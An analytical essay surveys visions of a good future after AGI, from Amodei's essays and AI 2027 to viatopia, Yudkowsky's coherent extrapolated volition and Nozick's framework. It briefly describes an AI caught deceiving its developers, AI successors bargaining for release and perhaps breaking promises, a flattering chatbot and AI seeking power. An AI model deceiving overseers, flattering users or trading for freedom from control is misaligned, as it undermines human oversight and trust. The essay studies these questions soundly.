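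By 2026 he was also worried about power within democracies. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies had gained, almost by accident. In June he wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or companies. He wants a regulator, modelled on the US aviation authority, that can block the release of dangerous models. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and give people facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's own.

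These rules about power are the most specific of any account in the table, but enforcement is their weak point. The coalition needs overwhelming force to deter its rivals, and a government with such force could turn it on its own citizens. Amodei suggests giving courts an off switch for autonomous weapons, or training the weapons to respond to lawful oversight. Either safeguard would have to be in place before the weapons exist.

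Amodei is less sure about wealth. He expects people to keep earning for a while, even after AI becomes better than them at most things, but thinks AI will eventually be so cheap and capable that the present economy will stop making sense. He says a basic income might then be a small part of the answer. He also mentions an economy of AI systems that give people resources according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. He says nobody has yet done a good job of envisioning what will be needed.

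His June 2026 essay focuses on the years before that. Governments could insure workers against falling wages and give employers tax incentives not to lay people off. If job losses were large and permanent, governments could pay a basic income, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, or give everyone a capital account. He leaves the question of purpose to society, because he thinks policy can only give people more time to answer it.

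He also appeals to the rich. In a passage from *The Adolescence of Technology* that the personal blog cyanbane quotes, he recalls that Rockefeller and Carnegie felt a strong obligation to society, and says that those who lead AI's boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Rockefeller and Carnegie gave away vast sums but largely decided what the money was for, so they are better examples of giving away wealth than power.

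Almost none of the published accounts say how people should treat AI systems. The omission is serious because, on some moral views, the treatment of digital minds could determine whether the whole future is good. Amodei imagines AI systems that run an economy and choose which people to reward, but he doesn't discuss what anyone would owe the systems.

### A committee, two detours and a contest

*AI 2027* describes how the world reaches a good future in more detail than the future itself. In the slowdown ending, researchers at the leading American company catch their most advanced AI deceiving them. They shut it down, go back to designs whose reasoning people can read, and build safer successors. The United States and China reach a settlement with help from their AIs. Diseases become curable, poverty ends, and most people live on a generous basic income or do jobs the government invented for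 them.

But a small committee of company and government leaders controls the AIs, and everyone else depends on its goodwill. Kokotajlo and his co-authors didn't recommend this path and warned that it relied on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. Keeping the struggle for power in the story makes the ending more believable but much less attractive.

Existential Hope's pathways avoid this ending by changing the technology. In the tool pathway, people use powerful AI for particular tasks such as research and medicine, but don't build general systems that act on their own. People still make the decisions, and nobody has to align a superintelligence. This depends on companies and armies choosing not to build systems that could give them an advantage over their rivals.

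The defence pathway draws on an idea from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2023 he argued for speeding up technologies, such as better vaccines and more secure software, that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. If many groups could defend themselves, they wouldn't need a single authority to keep them safe. The pathway depends on defence taking fewer resources than attack. If a few people with an AI could design a virus faster than thousands of towns could protect themselves, spreading the technology widely would make everyone less safe.

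The Future of Life Institute's contest came closest to posing the forum author's question, since entrants had to supply a timeline as well as stories about daily life. But the rules required every entry to assume that by 2045 AGI had existed for at least five years, there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power. Entrants could explain how the world had managed this, but they could not submit a future in which AGI upset the balance. The contest could therefore produce attractive and detailed worlds without showing that any of them was likely.

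### Would abundance make war pointless?

The idea that abundance encourages cooperation depends on people caring less about each extra thing they get. Suppose two rival states own $n$ units of resources each, and the winner of a war would take everything and leave the loser with nothing. If $f(x)$ is how much a ruler values having $x$ units, war looks better than peace only when the chance of winning, $p$, is high enough:

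$$p > \frac{f(n)}{f(2n)}$$

If rulers value $x$ units of wealth at $f(x)=x/(1+x)$, which levels off as $x$ grows, a ruler with one unit would want a chance of winning above 75% before starting a war. A ruler with 100 units would want a chance above 99.5%, because doubling a huge fortune adds almost nothing. But if the ruler values every unit equally, the threshold is 50% however rich both sides are. Rulers who want to be richer than each other also gain nothing from general abundance, because only one can be the richest.

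Supporters of the idea also require that AI negotiators make agreements easy to find and enforce, and that attackers not have a large advantage over defenders. Even if both conditions hold, the argument applies only once abundance has arrived. Before that, states might fight to control the resources that will make everyone rich, and today's powerful states and companies could turn a head start into a permanent advantage.

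In a negotiated settlement, AI successors take most of the universe and people keep a limited part in which they can live well. This requires much less goodwill from the AIs, but they must have a reason to agree and then to keep their word. People might refuse to release them without a deal, or offer them something useful in exchange. The AIs might also want a reputation for honesty if they expect to deal with other powerful minds.

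People would lose most of their leverage once the AIs were free, so they would have to check beforehand that the AIs would keep the promise. That requires reading an AI's intentions reliably, and if people could do that, they could probably build an aligned AI and wouldn't need the deal. A far more intelligent AI might also leave no room for negotiation and make an offer that people had no power to refuse.

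Stratified Utopia proposes dividing the universe by distance to reach the kind of bargain that Moorhouse and MacAskill hoped would come from trade. Life near Earth stays recognisably human, for people who care about family, parties and sacred places. Life becomes stranger further out, where others can use the galaxies to create as many happy lives as possible. Under this division, each side gets about 99% of what it wants.

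This proposal works only while the two sides want different things. Someone who loves family life on Earth may also be horrified by cruelty in another galaxy, and a group that wants every possible resource will eventually want the solar system too. The proposal also leaves open how resources would be divided. Markets, bargaining, or even an autocrat who cared about both kinds of value could do it, though people on Earth might not feel secure relying on an autocrat.

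### Do the accounts leave out the journey?

A 2026 forum survey of visions for life after AGI noted that people agree much more easily on disaster than on flourishing. It also found that most visions don't explain how the world would get there. They describe a stable arrangement but skip the dangerous years when AI is becoming powerful, institutions aren't ready to manage it, and it isn't settled who will hold power.

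The table supports the survey's finding for Stratified Utopia and for Laine and Hinder. The proposals about abundance and a negotiated share do name what people would need, but they don't explain how people would get it in time. The finding doesn't fit *AI 2027*, which is almost entirely about the transition, or Amodei's 2026 essays. The survey mostly grouped proposals about the structure of society, so its finding is fair for those but too broad to apply to scenarios.

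The accounts with the most detailed paths, however, don't lead anywhere clearly good. *AI 2027* ends with a committee in charge. Amodei's policies cover the next few years and stop well before the new kind of economy he thinks people will eventually need. This is probably because a writer who starts from the present has to explain why the few companies and governments that hold most of the power would share it, while one who starts from a good future can assume they already have.

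In June 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI was likely within a year or two if current trends continued, so his 5 to 10 years of rapid progress would end between 2032 and 2038. He also complained that Congress can take several years to act. On his timetable, lawmakers would have to start on most of his proposals almost at once.

The survey also distinguishes visions of a destination from visions of a process. A negotiated share for humanity is a destination because it fixes the final arrangement. Viatopia is a process, as are communities that people are free to leave, because both set the conditions for good decisions and leave the result open. A process can succeed even if it leads somewhere nobody expected, provided people can still correct their mistakes, while a destination fails if people never reach it.

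Most of the accounts combine a destination with a process. Amodei gives a destination for health, including the 95% cut in cancer, and a process for work and meaning, which he expects people to settle through experiment. Altman's destination is cheap superintelligence for everyone, and his process is a society that he is confident will "learn and adapt quickly." Stratified Utopia fixes who gets what but leaves each group to decide how to live.

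Amodei specifies an outcome where nearly everyone agrees on one, as with cancer, and describes a process where they don't. That is sensible, since a process lets people go on disagreeing. But the forum author was already happy to imagine a world with better medicine. The forum author lacked an account of how people would find meaning and treat one another, which Amodei leaves open.

### Is half an account worth having?

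In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei says he thinks a good AI future is worth describing. He had talked little about AI's benefits because he didn't want to sound like a propagandist or a prophet, but he came to believe that fear isn't enough to make people cooperate, and that they need something to fight for. He expected many of his details to be wrong, and hoped that experts in biology, economics and international relations would use the essay as a starting prompt for a better version.

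A partial account can also give people a standard to check outcomes against. Amodei suggests that, within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, poor countries should be healthier than rich countries are today. That leaves out nearly everything else about life there, but officials could measure it. If they found that the new medicines had reached only rich countries, they would know something had gone wrong. They couldn't check outcomes this way against "rapid growth in human flourishing", the phrase in the AI researchers' survey.

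A writer doesn't have to answer every question. An economist who works out how to share the wealth doesn't also need a theory of digital minds. The forum survey treats its visions as ingredients that people can combine. For example, abundance could provide the resources for communities that live in very different ways, and better defences could stop one community from conquering another.

Some parts of these accounts conflict with each other. The century of medical progress that Amodei describes relies on millions of AI geniuses working on their own, which the tool pathway rules out. The coalition he proposes would deny advanced chips to its rivals, while the defence pathway needs many independent groups to have powerful technology. A reader who combined the cures from one account with the safety of another might end up with a future that no one had shown to be possible. Short accounts make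 this mistake easy, because their writers don't have to say what they would give up.

People who can't agree on a vision may still agree on what to build first. The survey's main practical suggestion is to speed up work on tools that help people reason, make forecasts and negotiate, since nearly every vision needs them. A treaty with AI successors and a bargain between rival states would both go better if each side could check the other's claims. But much would depend on who owned the tools, because a system that is good at finding fair compromises could also help its owner take advantage of the other side.

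## Can we aim at a good future without describing it?

Some philosophers think people should agree on a good way of choosing the future after AGI without describing that future first. This would be like writing a constitution, which sets out who may make laws, how, and what nobody may do in the meantime, without deciding every later law. One of these philosophers, MacAskill, told 80,000 Hours that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

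If they are right, the forum author was looking for something nobody needs yet. But people still have to recognise a good way of choosing, which may be hard without some idea of where it should lead.

### Popper and the most urgent evil

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called utopian engineering, in which reformers settle on an ideal society and rebuild everything to match it. He thought nobody could resolve a disagreement about ideals by reason alone, so the reformers would end up suppressing people with different ideals. Rebuilding a society would also take so long that the reformers' successors might no longer share the original ideal.

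Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", which means finding and fighting the worst and most urgent evils one at a time. Piecemeal reformers plan only for single institutions, such as unemployment insurance or a court of arbitration. If a plan fails, it does limited damage and they can put it right. The futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar outlook "protopianism", as MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026).

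MacAskill sees much merit in this approach but doubts that it is enough for the arrival of superintelligence, when people would face many huge problems at once and need some way to rank them. Popper would start with the worst suffering, but that ranking works only for evils people can already see. A contented society could make serious mistakes about digital minds or population without anyone complaining.

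### Why Marx wrote no recipes

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wanted to change far more than Popper did, yet they refused to describe the result. In *On Marxian Utopophobia*, the political theorist David Leopold finds this surprising. Marx and Engels thought socialists needed a detailed account of what was wrong with capitalism, but not of what would replace it.

Other socialists of the time described the future in detail. Charles Fourier drew up hour-by-hour work schedules for his future communities, and Robert Owen specified cooling-off periods for divorce. Engels said that socialism would end the division between town and country, but he thought it utopian to say how. At times he discussed only what would disappear. Most hopes for advanced AI would not be utopian by his standard, because they list the evils it would remove.

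Leopold finds three arguments for this refusal in Marx and Engels, and rejects all of them as reasons to give up detailed plans altogether.

One objection to blueprints is that they are undemocratic, because they take decisions away from the people who will have to live with them. Engels expected a new generation to settle relations between the sexes without caring what anyone in his day thought. Leopold replies that a plan doesn't force or brainwash anybody. A guidebook may tell every visitor to Paris to go up the Eiffel Tower, but a tourist who hates heights can skip it and still use the book to decide where to go. This is a good defence of plans on paper. But if developers built a plan into a superintelligence that nobody could overrule, later generations couldn't skip the parts they disliked, and the democratic objection would be much stronger.

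Marx also thought accurate blueprints were impossible. In 1881 he criticised a Dutch proposal that a socialist congress discuss which laws socialists should pass after taking power. He wrote that the answer would depend on circumstances nobody could yet know, just as nobody before 1789 could have known how the French bourgeoisie would carry out its demands. Leopold agrees that nobody can predict such things, but argues that a plan can be useful without being accurate. A woman who plans where she wants to be in fifteen years won't foresee every job offer or death in the family, but planning still gives her more control over her life.

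Leopold adds that descriptions can motivate people as well as instruct them. The hero of William Morris's 1890 novel *News from Nowhere*, tired of political work that seems to achieve nothing, longs to see a single day of the socialist future. The forum author who asked about a typical day in 2050 may have wanted something similar.

Marx and Engels's boldest argument against blueprints is that they are unnecessary, because the new society is already developing inside the old one. Workers are like midwives, who may have to work hard to deliver a baby but don't design it. Leopold objects that Marx and Engels never explain what does determine the new society's design, and that capitalism's later history has made their confidence harder to share. People who expect competition or a superintelligence to produce a good society by itself also need to explain how it would do so.

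Leopold suspects that this refusal contributed to some of the twentieth century's disasters, because revolutionaries set out to change everything without thinking hard about which institutions would serve their values. An AI company that expects to transform the world and plans to work out the rest afterwards takes a similar risk.

### A waystation instead of a destination

MacAskill's proposal is more specific than Marx's and more ambitious than Popper's. He wants society to aim for viatopia, a state in which it is well placed to become near-best, even if nobody can say in advance what that would involve. The name means "by way of this place". MacAskill thinks people can identify a good position for society in the same way that lost hikers can see they should climb to higher ground and look around, even if they don't know where they should end up. He rejects utopianism, which picks the final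 state in advance, because so many past utopias now look dreadful.

To describe a good position, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's term "primary goods" for things that help with almost any plan, such as health and freedom. MacAskill suggests there are also "societal primary goods", which help a society whatever future its members are aiming for. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition, the ability to benefit from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

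A rich and safe society could still choose badly, so Forethought's essay adds conditions for choosing well. People should keep a wide range of futures possible, and be able and want to reflect on their values. They should organise debate so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help people get as much as possible of what they value. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn. MacAskill calls the list provisional and leaves a concrete account of viatopia to later essays.

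The list is less neutral than it looks. Some people's ideal society is primitivist, so they would not count advanced technology as a primary good. A religious community that is sure it knows the truth may not want its beliefs to depend on a debate. The conditions can also conflict, because a society that makes its arrangements hard to overturn gives up some of its options.

One commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we", arguing that if people were able to have a productive discussion about where to go, they would already have had it. The best reply is that people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about almost everything else, as rival parties do when they accept the same election rules. But parties accept defeat partly because they expect another chance to win. People who expected to lose control of the future permanently would have much less reason to respect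 the rules.

Markets let buyers and sellers reach results that nobody designed, but that alone doesn't make them a viatopia. Economists have proved that under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. At such a point, one person can still own nearly everything while billions are poor. Governments could prevent this by transferring wealth, but they would then have to decide what distribution is fair.

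### Who ends the long reflection?

MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", which MacAskill now regards as one possible form of viatopia. The long reflection is a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. In *The Precipice*, Ord makes it the second of three stages, after humanity reaches safety and before it sets out to achieve its full potential.

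We may not be able to make humanity safe without making permanent decisions. To prevent wars, engineered plagues and rogue AI, somebody would probably have to decide who may build powerful AI, who may settle other star systems, and who may use force against people who disobey. These are some of the questions that people were going to reflect on before deciding anything permanent.

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill called a version of this problem the lock-in paradox. If nobody restrained anyone, the most aggressive ideology might eliminate the others, so people may have to lock in a few rules to stop someone from locking in everything else. They could choose rules that are easy to reverse. For example, if governments banned the settlement of other star systems for 50 years and the ban was a mistake, people could still leave afterwards, but if allowing settlement was a mistake,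 it might be impossible to catch the ships.

This is a good reason to prefer the ban, but an agency able to stop every ship for 50 years might also be able to stay in power afterwards. Its founders would have to limit the agency as well as the rule.

Somebody also has to decide when the reflection is over. Requiring a two-thirds vote to end it would let just over a third of voters prolong it indefinitely, while requiring a two-thirds vote to continue it would let just over a third end it as soon as they liked the way things were going. MacAskill has suggested proceeding in steps, for example with a global constitutional convention that people keep extending as they discover more to consider. Nobody would have to fix the end date in advance, but delegates who benefited from delay would have a motive to keep raising new issues.

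Another commenter on Forethought's newsletter suggested "a Viatopia 'all the way down'", in which society never treats any answer as final. This suits questions that people can reopen, such as how to run schools, but works less well for choices with a deadline. For example, distant galaxies are slowly moving out of reach, so a civilisation that never decided whether to settle them would eventually lose the chance.

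People would probably do much of their reflecting with AI advisers. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a few people at a few companies now decide how such systems behave. An adviser that flattered its users, as one version of ChatGPT did, would confirm whatever they already believed. MacAskill would like advisers to help people think through ethical dilemmas without pushing a particular moral theory.

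MacAskill also considers giving AI systems a broad goal of their own: a world in which power is widely distributed, AI is not in charge and people can reflect. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, objected that an AI with no idea of a good world might be safer, since it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this a great argument but wasn't sure whether it worked. He replied that AI systems learn from text written by people with goals, so a system that isn't given a goal might pick up a bad one. If he is right, developers will need at least a rough description of a good future when they train their systems.

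### What would people want if they knew more?

The commenter who wanted viatopia "all the way down" also asked whether a safe superintelligence wouldn't be much better than people at answering questions about how society should live. Yudkowsky (2004) had already proposed a way for a superintelligence to answer such questions on people's behalf in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it contains one. The diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but Yudkowsky would say his "volition" is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

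A superintelligence would do the same for everyone, starting from a model of each living person's mind. It would work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together" with other people. Someone might want to kill an enemy out of hatred but also hope to become a person who doesn't hate. If they would be horrified by the killing once their hatred had faded, Yudkowsky wouldn't count the wish to kill as part of their volition.

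The AI would also estimate how reliable each extrapolation was. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today, "spread" for how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not.

The extrapolated wishes of different people cohere when many of them strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

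Where people's wishes don't cohere, the AI should leave them alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example in which nobody wants to be killed by a machine that makes paperclips, but people disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect them from the machine and let them choose their own pizza. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely", with the AI calling a programmer or shutting itself down.

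The programmers could then try another definition of what people would want, but not indefinitely. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

Yudkowsky intended the extrapolation as a starting point. It would first be used to find out what should replace it, which might be a legislature, a constitution or something nobody has thought of. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that his rules about coherence could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first version. He then treated those rules as possible rules for a later society instead of part of the starting procedure.

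The best argument for the proposal is that people who disagree about the answer might still agree on what question the AI should answer. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one halfway between, but both might let the AI work out the mass from evidence. The comparison is weaker for morality, as Arbital concedes, because people with different values may not reach the same answer however much they learn.

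### Checking an answer nobody can look up

If an AI reported that humanity would want something strange after a thousand years of growing wiser, nobody could check the report, because those thousand years wouldn't have happened. Developers could test shorter extrapolations. For example, an AI could predict how a hundred people would vote on a moral question after six months of study, and researchers could keep the prediction secret until the vote. A good record would be evidence that the method worked over six months, but not over the much longer periods where the proposal is most useful and nobody can run the test.

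Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. But he imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, when even most opponents of slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who vetoed everything shocking would therefore block moral progress, but one who approved shocking things on trust might miss a serious error.

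He replies that even a mistaken veto is safe, because stopping the AI before it is irrevocably in charge leaves humanity no worse off than before. He would let programmers switch the system off but never steer it, and allow them about three attempts. The judge could still prevent an obvious disaster, but couldn't confirm that the extrapolation was right. Switching the system off is also risky if a more careless project is close behind.

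People's extrapolated wishes might also be nasty. Yudkowsky admits that if only 20% of people cared about fairness, the other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create and torture innocent minds. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

Giving strong preferences extra influence protects some victims. In Arbital's example, a small group that cared deeply about animals could outweigh a majority with little interest in hurting them. But the details of the bargaining matter a great deal. Bostrom had suggested a negotiation in which, if the parties failed to agree, a lottery would choose one of them as dictator. Thomas Cederborg objected that this could hand the future to people who truly wanted to make everyone else suffer. Suppose they are 1% of the population, heaven is worth 1, nothing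 at all is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. For everyone else, the lottery is worth

$$0.99\times 1 + 0.01\times(-100) = -0.01$$

The other 99% would be better off with nothing than with the lottery, so the 1% could demand all the resources in return for calling it off. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted the objection and added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to carry out the proposal.

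Arbital advises against giving this task to the first powerful AI. Developers would first use a more limited system to end the immediate danger and attempt the extrapolation later. Like the long reflection, this plan requires someone to make the world safe before anyone knows what humanity wants.

### A right to leave, and who enforces it

Yudkowsky also considered giving each person their own extrapolated wish, but rejected this as a starting point. He thought people could move from a collective decision to separate ones but not back, so any mistake in the rules between individuals would be permanent. Robert Nozick, by contrast, began with individuals. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he listed people such as Picasso, Moses, Gandhi and Elizabeth Taylor, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them.

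Nozick's thought experiment asks readers to imagine any world they like, with any inhabitants. The inhabitants can then imagine worlds of their own and leave for them. If someone imagines a world where everybody serves him, the servants will leave. A world lasts only if everyone who could leave would rather stay, so nobody can keep others there on much worse terms than those people could get elsewhere.

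Real people can't create worlds by imagining them, so Nozick proposed a framework in which people found communities, try them out and leave the ones they dislike. A community could ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members had chosen to live there. He thought that people who know little about the ideal society would do better to try many designs and filter out the bad ones than to pick one in advance. Writers on life after AGI have revived the idea, often hoping that abundance would make new communities easier to start.

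A right to leave does little unless somebody enforces it. If a community won't let its members go, an outside authority has to force it to, and people can't leave that authority without losing its protection. Nozick accepts a central authority for this purpose. The usual defence is that people already live under states they can't easily escape, and that an authority confined to a few tasks is less dangerous than one that tries to make everyone good. Its founders could also divide it into several bodies so that no single one could seize power.

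The defence is reasonable for communities of roughly equal strength. After AGI, one community might have far better weapons than the rest, and the authority would have to be even stronger. Dividing the authority would make a takeover harder, but might also make it too slow to stop a community that could attack within hours.

The authority would also need to decide who had the right to leave. A six-year-old can't judge whether to leave her parents' sect, and by eighteen she may never have heard of an alternative. A digital mind might depend on a computer that its community owned, so it could leave only if someone offered it another computer and made sure that the community didn't keep a copy of the mind. To enforce the right fairly, the authority would need to know whose interests count, which is one of the hardest questions about the future.

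### Would either approach settle whether to wait?

MacAskill asks whether people should speed up AI, to cure disease and create abundance as fast as possible, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. He thinks people can't decide this by aiming for piecemeal improvement, or that doing so might encourage them to take short-term benefits at the expense of the long run.

Suppose a government could delay superintelligence by five years. At today's rate, about 310 million people would die in that time, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. Popper's advice to attack the most urgent evils first would therefore favor hurrying. But he also wanted reforms to be small enough to undo, and releasing a superintelligence could be the largest and least reversible step people have ever taken, which is a strong reason to wait. These two pieces of advice usually agree,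 because the remedy for an urgent evil is usually small and reversible, like opening a clinic that can close if it fails.

Someone aiming for viatopia would also have reasons both to speed up advanced AI and to delay it. Abundance and scientific knowledge are reasons for speed, while low risk and time for reflection are reasons for delay. Delay could make war easier or harder to avoid, depending on whether rival countries joined the delay or used it to catch up.

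By the definition of viatopia, the government should choose whichever option is more likely to put society on track for a near-best future. If hurrying gave a 60% chance of this and waiting gave 65%, it should wait, but if waiting would let a less careful country take the lead, reducing the chance to 55%, it should hurry. These percentages are invented, and the idea of viatopia doesn't provide better ones. Unlike the piecemeal approach, the definition specifies what to estimate, but most of the argument about delay is over the estimates.

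The answer also depends on whose future counts. In Bostrom's timing model, counting future generations lengthened the best delay from about nine years to nearly 70. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might say a society that let 310 million of them die was already off track. MacAskill wants a waystation that people with different values can share, but they would have to settle part of this disagreement before reaching it.

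### How much description comes back?

Each proposal leaves the final future open, but people would still have to describe a good deal in advance.

| Proposal | What people still have to describe |
|---|---|
| Piecemeal improvement | Today's worst evils, and any new ones that AI might bring |
| Marx's refusal of blueprints | A historical process that would produce good institutions without a designer |
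| Viatopia | Institutions that keep people rich, safe, thoughtful and able to change course |
| Long reflection | What counts as safe, who takes part, and how it ends |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Whose minds to include, what it means to know more, and when to switch off |
| Nozick's framework | Who may leave, where they can go, and who protects them |

Most of these are descriptions of institutions, so people could draft and argue about them now without deciding what to do with distant galaxies or whether a blissful digital mind has a good life. That makes the task much smaller than describing a near-best future.

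Aiming for viatopia doesn't remove the need to describe daily life, because people could spend decades or centuries in this waystation. If superintelligence arrived soon and society reached viatopia, the forum author's typical day in 2050 would be a day there. Some people would be deliberating about the future of the universe, but most would still need an income, a reason to get up and some protection from whoever enforced the rules. Forethought's list includes abundance and reflection, but it doesn't cover how people would share the abundance or what they would do when they weren't reflecting.
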